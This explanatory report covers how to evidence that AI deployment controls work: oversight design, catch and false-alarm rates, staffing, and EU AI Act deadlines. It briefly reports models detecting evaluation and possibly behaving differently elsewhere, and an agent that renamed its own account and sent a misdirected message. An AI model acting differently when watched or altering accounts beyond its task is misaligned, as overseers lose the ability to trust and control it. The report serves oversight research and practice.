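# Evidence that AI deployment controls work: human oversight, monitoring and incident logs

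## What a control is and what counts as evidence that it works

AI deployment controls are the measures an organisation uses to prevent, detect or correct failures of an AI system in use. Banks, hospitals and public offices use AI systems to sort applications, draft letters and recommend decisions, and they commonly assure the public that people oversee the AI, monitor its behaviour after release and record incidents. Each of these assurances can be true even if the control achieves nothing. An overseer can approve every output unread, a monitoring chart can track the wrong quantity, and an incident log can stay empty because nobody knew where to send a report. People who set up or judge such controls therefore need to know what would count as evidence that they work.

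Responsibility usually falls on two organisations. The provider develops the AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it. They also tend to hold different evidence. The provider usually has the technical documentation and the results of early tests, while the deployer employs the people who watch the system and receives the complaints.

Tests before release cannot settle whether the controls work. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give three reasons in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers run such tests mostly in controlled settings, which leave out much of what happens in real use. The same input can produce different outputs on different occasions. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the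 suspicion that they behave differently elsewhere. Developers therefore need to keep measuring after release, though Rao and colleagues find the methods for doing so, and even the vocabulary, still "nascent". A test of the model also leaves out the people around it. If reviewers have to catch the model's mistakes, only a test of the reviewers, under their usual workload, can show whether they do.

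### The benefits office

In an invented example, a benefits office receives 50,000 claims a month. An AI system reads each claim and recommends a decision. 1% of its recommendations, or 500 a month, are seriously wrong. For example, they would refuse money to someone who qualifies or grant it to someone who does not. The office employs ten reviewers, who can accept a recommendation, change it or pass the claim to a senior colleague.

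If the reviewers look at every claim, each handles 5,000 a month. Over twenty working days of seven and a half hours, that is 250 claims a day, or 108 seconds per claim without a break. Two or three of those 250 contain a serious error. Reviewers who accepted every claim without reading it would still be right about 99% of the time, and the office could truthfully report 50,000 completed reviews.

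### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

Auditors and security engineers sort controls by when they act. A preventive control acts before a failure can do harm, as when the office's software holds back every letter until a reviewer confirms the decision. A detective control finds failures that have already happened, for example when a senior colleague rereads a sample of last week's letters. A corrective control repairs the damage or removes its cause, for instance by reopening wrongly refused claims or withdrawing a faulty version of the AI.

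Human oversight can be a preventive, detective or corrective control, depending on where the person sits in the workflow. A reviewer who must approve a decision before it takes effect is a preventive control. The same reviewer reading letters that went out last week is a detective control, and a manager with the authority to switch the system off is a corrective control. A description of human oversight is therefore incomplete unless it includes what the person sees, when they see it, and what they can still change.

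Monitoring after deployment is a detective control. It measures the system in real use but does not stop anything by itself. An alarm about a sudden rise in refusals protects claimants only if someone reads it and acts.

Logging mainly supports the other controls. An event log is a time-ordered record of what the system received, did and produced, and of what people did in response. An incident log lists the events in which the system caused or contributed to harm. The office needs both logs to find out what went wrong and whom to compensate, but neither prevents a wrong letter from going out.

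Each kind of control needs its own measurements as evidence that it works. The main measure for a preventive control is the catch rate, the share of wrong or dangerous outputs that an overseer or monitor stops. This needs to be paired with the false alarm rate, the share of acceptable outputs it wrongly stops. A detective control also has a detection delay, the time between a failure and the moment the responsible organisation notices it. For a corrective control, the measure is how many of the people affected got a remedy, and how soon.

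Controls also depend on one another, which separate scores can hide. Suppose the reviewers stop 300 of the month's 500 serious errors. Those 300 are near misses, meaning they could have caused harm but did not. The other 200 reach claimants. If monitoring and complaints together uncover 100 of these and the office corrects 80, 120 people are left with a seriously wrong decision. The correction team can report that it resolved 80% of known cases, but it resolved only 40% of the errors that reached claimants. Even if it corrected every known case, 100 claimants would still have a wrong decision because nobody found the error.

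### Design, implementation and operation

Auditors assess a control's design, implementation and operating effectiveness separately. The design is sound if carrying out the control as described would deal with the failure in question. The control is implemented if it exists in the working system, not only in the plan. It operated effectively if it did what it was designed to do over a stated period.

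One rule in the benefits office is that no refusal goes out until a reviewer has read the claimant's documents. The design is sound because a wrong refusal usually contradicts something in the documents, and reviewers have the authority to change the decision and enough time set aside to read them. In March an auditor checks a reviewer's screen and finds that the "confirm" button stays locked until the documents are open, so the rule passes on implementation too.

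In May a manager moves six of the ten reviewers to the telephone line. The remaining four keep up by opening the documents and confirming within seconds. The written rule and the software haven't changed, and every refusal in June still has an entry showing that someone opened the file. Suppose 100 of June's serious errors are wrong refusals and the reviewers stop five of them. The rule is well designed and its lock works, but its catch rate that month is 5%. Inspecting the lock again would not reveal the failure. To find it, the auditor has to examine the decisions as well as the clicks, over a period rather than on a single day.

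A control can also fail because it is badly designed, even when people carry it out correctly. For example, reviewers who see only the AI's summary of each claim may follow their instructions perfectly and still miss every error that the summary leaves out. More training would not help them catch those errors.

Accountants make this distinction in SOC 2 reports, a common type of report on service companies. A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, often six months or a year. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists SOC 2 certifications among the assurances that leading AI developers publish. A buyer should check the report's type, period and list of controls, since a report on data security doesn't cover whether reviewers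 catch wrong decisions.

Findings about a control's operation also go out of date. Gomez and colleagues judge that assurance about a model's own behaviour decays fastest, because attack techniques and models keep changing. They think assurance about logging, access and monitoring lasts longer, and assurance about who may decide what lasts longest. This ranking is their reasoned judgement rather than a measurement, and the benefits office is an exception, since a staffing decision there undid the review within weeks. It is sensible to repeat the test on a fixed date, and also after any change to the model, the software, the staffing or the kind of claims coming in.

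### Five grades of evidence

Evidence that a control works comes in five grades, from a statement of what should happen to a measurement of what the control changed for the people it protects.

| Evidence | Example in the benefits office | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | A rule that a reviewer reads the documents before any refusal | What the office has decided should happen, and who answers for it | Whether anyone follows the rule |
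| Configured system | A "confirm" button that stays locked until the documents are open | That the control exists on the day of the inspection | Whether it stays on, and whether people use it with care |
| Records of operation | A month of confirmations with names and times | That the control ran, how often, and where it lapsed | Whether the confirmations were right |
| Results of a test | The share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers stop | How well the control catches known faults under the test's conditions | How it handles faults that nobody thought to plant |
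| Measured reduction in harm | Wrong decisions that reach claimants, with the review and without it | Whether the control leaves people better off | Which part of the control made the difference |

A policy is weak evidence that a control works, but the other grades of evidence depend on it, because an auditor needs a rule about who reads what, and by when, to compare the records with. The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* similarly recommends that organisations document and implement their controls, then reassess the risks to verify that the controls are effective. Many organisations could show that they had documented their controls long before they could show that they had verified them.

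Records of operation are the easiest evidence to misread, because they look like results. Fifty thousand recorded confirmations show only that someone clicked "confirm" fifty thousand times. An empty incident log is equally consistent with an office having no incidents or failing to notice them. Records are much more informative when they include details that the office did not collect in order to look good, such as the seconds between opening a file and confirming, or the decisions that claimants later overturned on appeal.

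Morgan (2026) proposes a record-keeping method for this stage. Each control has an owner and a verification schedule, and a reviewer marks it as supported, partially supported or unsupported, based on "verifiable artefacts rather than declarative claims". The method has not been tried in a working organisation. The middle category is useful in practice because it covers a control that has a policy and a locked button but has not been tested.

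A test shows more because the tester already knows the right answers. The benefits office might add 50 seeded errors, which are known faults planted on purpose, to the reviewers' ordinary files. If the reviewers catch 30, the catch rate is 60%, and the office can estimate that about 200 of its 500 real errors get through each month. That estimate holds only if the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones and the reviewers do not know which files contain them.

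Only a comparison can show that the control reduces harm. The office could introduce the review in half of its districts, chosen at random, and have independent experts re-examine a random sample of final decisions from both halves. Such a study takes months, and in many settings the worst harms are too rare to measure in that time. Withholding a control from some people may also be unacceptable. Organisations will often have to settle for a good test and an argument that connects its results to harm.

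That argument has to include false alarms, which a catch rate doesn't measure. Suppose the reviewers stop 300 of the 500 serious errors, a catch rate of 60%, but also wrongly change 1% of the 49,500 sound recommendations. They prevent 300 wrong decisions and create 495 new ones, so the total rises from 500 to 695. If the new errors are as serious as the old, claimants would be better off without the review.

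Auditors sort evidence in another way as well. Gomez and colleagues, who define assurance as evidence-backed statements that an organisation's governance, risk management and controls are effective, distinguish the information an internal auditor might see:

- structural, such as policies and organisation charts
- procedural, such as system documentation and the designs of controls
- operational, such as staff interviews, incident records and the results of internal tests
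- technical, such as logs, code and the monitoring systems themselves.

These categories describe where the auditor looks, not how much the evidence proves. An interview and a test result both count as operational, although the test is much stronger evidence of a catch rate. The categories help an auditor decide what access to demand. An auditor who receives only structural and procedural material can assess a control's design but can conclude nothing about its operation. Gomez and colleagues add that technical access improves assurance but raises the risk of leaks, so organisations have a legitimate reason to limit it, as well as a self-serving one. They also find little sign that the outside assurance AI developers buy today covers organisational controls. Most of it concerns particular capabilities and safeguards of the models.

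Controls need stronger evidence when errors can do more harm. A policy and some records may be enough for a tool that suggests subject lines for internal emails. If an error could leave someone unable to pay rent, a claim that people oversee the system should rest on at least a test of that oversight.

### Three frameworks that ask for controls

Three documents shape most of what organisations promise about their AI controls. Two are voluntary and one is law.

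The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which the US agency published in 2023, is voluntary. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and Morgan summarises its emphasis as monitoring, incident response and continuous improvement over a system's whole life. NIST does not certify organisations against the framework, and each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate. An office that "follows the NIST framework" has therefore chosen a way to organise its work without committing to any particular catch rate.

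ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Morgan describes it as a management-system approach that stresses accountability, risk management and continual improvement. It is also voluntary, although a customer can require it in a contract. Unlike the NIST framework, it allows for certification, in which an outside body examines an organisation and confirms that it meets the requirements. The certificate is evidence that the organisation has a working system for setting up and reviewing controls, but it is much weaker evidence about any single control in a particular product.

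The EU AI Act is binding. It covers providers that put AI systems on the market in the European Union, wherever they are based, according to the scope clause in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It also places duties on deployers. The European Commission says the Act bans some practices, sets requirements for high-risk systems, adds transparency duties for others such as chatbots, and imposes no obligations on the rest. The requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, logging and human oversight. A system can be high-risk under either Annex I or Annex III. Annex I concerns AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Annex III names sensitive uses, including employment, education and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas.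 A system that helps a public authority decide who qualifies for benefits would normally fall under Annex III, which would make an EU benefits office that uses it a deployer of a high-risk system.

### When the EU duties begin

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, and on 2 August 2028, a year later than before, for products under Annex I (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). Legislators postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to the recitals that the Council of the EU (2026) published with the law.

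| Date | What begins or falls due |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application, including transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
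| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

Two articles that matter for controls are hard to place in this table. Article 72 requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities. On the wording alone, the postponement does not cover either article. The amended Article 113, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delays only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies to them. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* also gives that date.

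However, both articles concern high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, is in one of the delayed sections. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) is a set of slides for national delegations, presented while the law was still a proposal. It states that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, and that duties outside the delayed sections may apply on paper but "do not yet have practical effect". The slides' example is Article 86, on a person's right to an explanation of a decision. The same reasoning fits Articles 72 and 73, although the Commission did not name them there.

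Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, reads the law differently. Its *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists both articles as having applied to providers of certain Annex I products since 2 August 2026. This reading has a basis in the text, because the original Act delayed the Annex I classification together with "the corresponding obligations", wherever they appeared in the Act, and the Omnibus dropped that phrase. Read literally, the Omnibus brought the monitoring and reporting duties for these products forward by a year while delaying the rule that identifies the products.

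The rest of the law supports the Commission's view. Under the amended Article 111(2), only the Act's prohibitions apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the Chapter III date, which include every one on sale today, unless their design changes significantly from that date on. The Commission's guidance on the monitoring plans required by Article 72 is not due until September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties start. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists what authorities have enforced since August 2026 (the prohibitions, transparency, AI literacy and general-purpose models) and does not mention monitoring or incident reports for high-risk systems.

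The better reading is that Articles 72 and 73 formally apply but bind nobody until the classification rules start, in December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I. A court doesn't have to follow the slides, however, so a medical device maker that wants to avoid any risk would have its incident procedure ready now.

Under the recitals that the Council of the EU published, the benefits office's deadline depends on when its supplier's first unit of that type and model reached the EU market or entered service there, even if another customer was using it. If that happened before 2 December 2027 and the design does not change significantly afterwards, the provider and the office have until 2 August 2030 to comply, which is the deadline for systems meant for public authorities. A system that first appears after 2 December 2027 has to comply from the start.

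## Setting up human oversight

The benefits office employs ten reviewers, but it still has to decide which risk they should reduce, who should do the job, what they see, what they can stop, how much time they have, and whom they call when they can't handle a problem. It makes sense to start with the risk, because the right people, screens and hours all depend on it.

### The risk and the aim

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is successful to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. Under this definition, someone who happens to see the AI's output while doing other work is not an overseer, because nobody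 gave them that job.

"Errors" is too broad a risk to plan for. A wrong refusal can leave someone unable to pay rent this month, while a wrong grant may lead to a demand for repayment next year. The office might decide that a person must check every refusal before the letter goes out and that it can correct wrong grants later, a decision that determines much of the staffing.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims, each more demanding than the one before:

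- **Handover:** a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence, for instance when it cannot read a claimant's documents.
- **Error detection:** a person finds bad outputs among those that look normal and decides whether to override them.
- **Synergy:** a person corrects the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, ideally so that the two together do better than either would alone.

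A small expert desk may be enough for handover. Error detection takes far more work, because people have to examine claims that show no sign of trouble. The reviewers in the earlier example detected errors but didn't achieve synergy, since they stopped 300 errors and created 495 new ones, a net increase of 195.

### The overseers

Gaube and colleagues separate a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer contains the work, the AI system, the people who use it and the rules they work under. The oversight layer contains the people who watch over that work, with their own tools, hours and procedures. One person can have a role in both, like a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and also overrides its mistakes. A benefits reviewer who has to clear 250 claims a day and catch the AI's errors also has both roles, but the daily target measures only the claims cleared.

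The oversight layer usually needs several levels. Real-time oversight stops or changes single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks at many cases over days or weeks and changes the AI or the way people work with it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. In the benefits office, a reviewer corrects one claim. An analyst notices that refusals of self-employed people have doubled and gets the provider to fix the cause, and a compliance officer can insist on the fix. With reviewers alone, the office could keep correcting the same mistake without fixing its cause.

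When oversight is divided between people, some responsibilities may be left with no one. Gaube and colleagues found that this could happen with two formally appointed overseers when they applied their planning template to a hiring system. They also tried the template on air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These exercises show that writing down an oversight arrangement exposes gaps in it, but they did not measure whether the arrangement prevented harm.

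For the individual overseer, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant change to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough to recognise the risk and the action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the person can choose that action and carry it through, which requires a clear head and the ability to stay attentive.
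- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible for the outcome. It would therefore be unfair to blame a reviewer who lacked any of those three, although organisations may be tempted to. The four conditions come from conceptual analysis, not from an experiment. They work well as a checklist for finding faults, since an overseer who lacks any of them is unlikely to be much use. It is harder to establish that someone meets them all. The best way to show that a reviewer knows enough to recognise a wrong refusal is to test whether they recognise one.

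### What they see and what they can stop

Gaube and colleagues give three reasons why overseers can miss an error: the relevant information is unavailable, they fail to notice it, or they misinterpret it. For example, an AI might refuse a claim because of income from a job that has ended. If the letter from the former employer is missing from the reviewer's screen, the remedy is better software. If the letter is there but on page 31 of 40, the remedy is a better layout. If the reviewer reads it without knowing that the rules disregard income from a job that has ended, the remedy is better training. Gaube and colleagues also conclude from earlier research that explanations written by the AI do not guarantee understanding or reliable intervention.

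The problem grows with AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a database. A reviewer can't read everything a long-running agent has done. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, recommend showing reviewers the proposed effects, the checks already made, the remaining uncertainty and the decision required.

How much power an overseer needs depends on the system. Sterz and colleagues suggest that the overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a tool that assesses university applications might only need to be able to disregard its advice and report problems to the provider. They warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the person influence. A broken stop button is one, and an office system that accepts a reviewer's correction and then restores the AI's recommendation overnight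 would be another. Such arrangements may also affect how overseers see their role. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one.

An option must also be practical to use. If a manager switches the AI off, 50,000 claims a month still arrive, and few managers will dare to switch it off without a plan for handling them.

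### Time, incentives and someone to call

For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran workshops in which four groups of three people oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for undeserved points where they thought the AI was weak, or to concentrate on borderline cases. They wanted to have a clear role, understand how the AI reached its grades, contribute meaningfully and have contact with other overseers. The study is small and does not establish which approach catches more errors. But it suggests that people given too little time will start choosing cases for themselves, so the organisation would do better to decide openly which cases to check.

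Reviewers' incentives matter as much as the time they have. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. A benefits reviewer who stops to query a claim falls behind colleagues who don't. The office could reduce this pressure by counting a justified query as finished work and allowing more time for difficult claims.

Reviewers can correct a single wrong refusal themselves, but they also need a contact who can change or suspend the system if they see the same mistake ten times in a morning. The office should name that person and a deputy, state when they are available and how quickly they must answer, and decide what happens to the affected claims in the meantime. Holding the claims is the safer default for refusals, but delaying an urgent payment may do as much harm as a mistake, so the office might pay first and check afterwards.

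### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns the system, so its duties fall mainly on the provider. Under the text adopted in 2024, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The measures must fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them in, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable overseers to:

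- understand its capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Remote biometric identification has a stricter rule. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

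Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system's operation. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Both articles are in the postponed part of the Act, so they will not apply to a benefits system until December 2027 at the earliest.

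Of the four conditions in Sterz and colleagues, the articles cover causal power and epistemic access well. They cover self-control only in part, through automation bias, and do not mention the overseer's intentions. They also set no minimum time per case, no ratio of overseers to decisions and no catch rate. "Necessary support" can reasonably include enough time, but the office has to work out how much is enough.

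Apart from the biometric rule, neither article requires a person to approve every output, but data protection law may. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A public office would therefore usually need a law authorising it to send out benefit decisions that no person has seen.

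### Four forms of oversight

**Approval of each action** means that the system waits for a person's approval before it does anything. This is the most direct way to prevent harm and suits actions that are rare, serious or irreversible, but reviewing every action is exhausting. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague for information. It renamed its own account after that colleague, sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. A rule requiring approval for account changes and outgoing messages would have let a person review both without having to review the other 96.

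**Approval of a plan** lets a person cover many steps with one decision and correct a misunderstanding before work begins. But a system can depart from a good plan or carry it out badly. Wang and colleagues used a language model to trace 95 failed agent runs back to their earliest fault. In 37 runs, the fault arose in setting the scope or deciding what to do. In the other 58 it arose later, mostly while the agent was carrying out a step. Someone approving the plan at the start could have prevented at most 39% of these failures, and probably fewer, because agents also revise their plans along the way.

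**Review of a sample** is practical at any volume. If the sample is random, it also gives a fair estimate of the error rate in the unreviewed cases, including kinds of error nobody expected. But it protects only the people whose cases are in the sample, so it suits decisions that the organisation can still reverse.

**Intervention on alert** lets the system run until a rule, a confidence score or a second model flags a case. This concentrates people's time where errors are most likely, provided that the alert is good. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, express the reliability of such an arrangement as

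R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases that the system handles alone, a is how often it is right on those, and h is how often the reviewers are right on the rest. They tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records and sent the cases in which an agent stated low confidence to human review. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, however, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Two systems with almost the same accuracy can therefore need very different amounts of oversight, depending on how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

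These percentages are not a guide to staffing elsewhere, because they depend on an assumed value for h, and a target of 76% would be far too low for benefit claims. The formula still shows that review helps only if people are right more often than the AI on the cases they receive.

The four forms combine well. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the teams interviewed use a second model to score each answer. They send experts the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Experts can then find errors in the sample that the scoring model missed.

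### How people oversee agents in practice

The most quoted figures on how much oversight agents receive also come from Pan and colleagues, who surveyed practitioners and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Wang and colleagues describe the source as a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% run at most ten steps before a person intervenes and 74% rely primarily on human evaluation, but the first figure is based on 60 answers and the second on only 31. The 74% figure comes from a question about how teams check whether outputs are correct, which they can do during development as well as in use, and respondents could choose several answers. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own networks and advise against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. The step limit also measures only how often a person has the chance to intervene.

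For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about overseeing agents that write software. Some of the oversight took place before the agent started, when developers agreed a plan with it, split the job into small pieces and set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete. They rarely watched the agent work, perhaps because the pieces were so small. They talked most about reviewing the finished code.

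That review was hard, partly because the developers hadn't written the code themselves. After each correction, they also had to review all the code again, since the agent might have changed other parts. One developer working on a larger system still did so, saying, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." But many took shortcuts. They assumed the agent had followed the agreed plan, accepted passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the code. They also trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One had released a feature in a programming language they had learned less than a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that "they looked legit". Reviewers who can't judge the code lack epistemic access even if they read all of it.

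Passing tests are also weak evidence that a coding agent's work is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent and resolved only 28 of 71 defects that the supplied checks did not reveal.

Dhanorkar and colleagues present the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. Their evidence is limited because 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and because interviews cannot measure how many errors got through. Even so, experienced people with good tools and an interest in the result took shortcuts. An organisation should expect its own overseers to do the same, and should decide in advance which shortcuts it can accept.

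### The staffing calculation

If a proper review of a benefit claim takes three minutes, reviewing 50,000 claims a month takes 2,500 hours. Each of the ten reviewers works about 150 hours a month, of which perhaps 130 remain after breaks, meetings and training. Together they have 1,300 hours, enough to review 26,000 claims, which leaves the office 1,200 hours short.

If 15,000 of the recommendations are refusals and they contain 100 of the month's 500 serious errors, the other 400 are in the 35,000 grants. The office could close the gap in several ways.

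| Way to close the gap | What it involves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Hire more reviewers | 20 reviewers instead of ten | The cost of ten more salaries |
| Shorten the review | 94 seconds per claim | Almost half of the reading time |
| Hold every claim until someone has reviewed it | 26,000 decisions a month | Speed: the queue grows by 24,000 claims a month |
| Review a random 26,000 claims | All 1,300 hours | Any check on the other 24,000, with about 240 serious errors |
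| Review refusals only | 750 hours | Any check on grants, with 400 serious errors |
| Review the 5,000 claims with the lowest confidence scores | 250 hours | Any check on errors the AI made with confidence |

Only hiring keeps the full review without delaying claimants. Even with 20 reviewers, the office would have just 100 spare hours, so a few absences would bring back the shortfall. Shortening the review is the easiest option to hide, because the office can still report that a person reviews every claim.

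A mixture is often better. The office could review all 15,000 refusals (750 hours), the 5,000 grants with the lowest confidence scores (250 hours) and a random 2,000 of the remaining grants (100 hours). This would leave 200 hours for difficult claims, calls to senior colleagues and sick leave. Every refusal would get three minutes of review, but the office would send out 28,000 grants that no person has seen.

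How bad that is depends on how well the confidence scores pick out errors. If the 5,000 flagged grants contain 200 of the 400 errors, about 187 of the other 200 will be in the unseen grants, where reviewers cannot stop them. The random sample should contain about 13 errors, from which the office could estimate that between 100 and 310 are getting through unseen. That assumes the reviewers recognise every error in the sample, so it would be sensible to give those claims more than three minutes. The flagged grants need care too, because the AI is right on 96% of them, and reviewers who are right less often than that would add more errors than they correct.

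### The records each arrangement leaves

Each form of oversight leaves different records, and each set of records has its own gap.

| Arrangement | Records it leaves | What they cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Each proposed action, the decision on it, who made it and when | Whether the person considered it |
| Approval of a plan | The approved version and the changes people asked for | Whether the system kept to the plan |
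| Review of a sample | How the office drew the sample, and the finding on each case | Which of the unsampled cases are wrong |
| Intervention on alert | The alert rule, each alert, the response and the time it took | Errors that raised no alert |

Whatever the arrangement, the office should also keep its assignments of responsibility, training records and staff rotas, and records of any calls to senior colleagues and their outcomes. The assignments and training records help to show that overseers have the authority and competence that Article 26 requires. Dividing the reviewers' hours on the rota by the number of claims gives the most time they could have spent on each claim, on average. When the manager in the earlier example moved six of the ten reviewers to the telephone line, the remaining four had 520 hours for 50,000 claims, or about 37 seconds per claim. The office could have calculated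 this before it sent the first wrong letter.

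## Testing whether overseers catch errors

Reviewers at the benefits office spend an average of 37 seconds on each claim. That is a good reason to expect them to miss errors, but the office can't work out from it how many they miss. A rota that allowed plenty of time per claim wouldn't show that reviewers use the time well, either. To measure how well they catch errors, the office has to plant some and count how many the reviewers find. Organisations more often cite evidence that is easier to collect.

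### Clicks, certificates and override rates

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, sometimes disregards approval clicks because they are such weak evidence of a real review. In one example from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a hiring manager rubber-stamps the rejection of candidates whom an automated process has marked red. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated decisions, even if the manager carefully weighs the candidates who scored well.

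A training certificate is not much better evidence that overseers catch errors. Training usually covers automation bias, which can make people miss a problem because the system raised no alert, or follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Training can reduce the bias, but a certificate doesn't show by how much.

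Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect some auditors to turn Article 14 of the EU AI Act into a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had adequate training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. An office could pass every item even if its reviewers catch no errors. Langer and colleagues describe an alternative test, which has overseers watch the system for a set period and records whether the overseers detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly.

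The override rate, the share of all outputs that overseers change or reject, seems to show more directly whether oversight works. According to Green, developers of risk-scoring tools cite overrides as evidence that people remain in charge. Some official guidance also warns that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the machine too often.

Suppose two teams each review 50,000 claims in a month, 500 of which have wrong recommendations. Team A stops 300 of the 500 (60%) and wrongly changes 2% of the 49,500 sound recommendations, or 990. Team B stops only 100 (20%) and wrongly changes 2.4% of the sound ones, or 1,188. Team A overrides 1,290 recommendations in total and Team B 1,288, so both have an override rate of about 2.6%. A manager who saw only that rate could not tell that Team A stops three times as many errors.

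The override rate is misleading here because sound recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1. Most overrides in both teams are mistakes, and a small difference in the false alarm rate is enough to hide a large difference in the catch rate. Setting a target for overrides would make this problem worse, since a reviewer could meet it by changing claims at random.

A high override rate can make human oversight look active even when the overrides are the problem. Green cites evidence from several parts of the United States that judges often overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, which increased detention. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

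### Separating skill from caution

A catch rate is also hard to interpret without a false alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, uses both rates to measure separately how well people distinguish errors from correct outputs and how readily they object. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

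The measure of skill is d-prime, written d′:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 2% becomes −2.05. For Team A, d′ is 0.25 − (−2.05), or 2.3, and for Team B it is 1.1. A reviewer with a d′ of zero overrides sound and wrong recommendations equally often. With the same 2.6% override rate, such a reviewer would stop about 13 of the 500 errors and wrongly change about 1,277 sound recommendations.

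The criterion, c, measures caution and equals minus half the sum of the same two z values. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models that oversee other AI, explains d′ as "how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer". The criterion is where the overseer draws the line between them. A higher c means the overseer needs stronger evidence before objecting.

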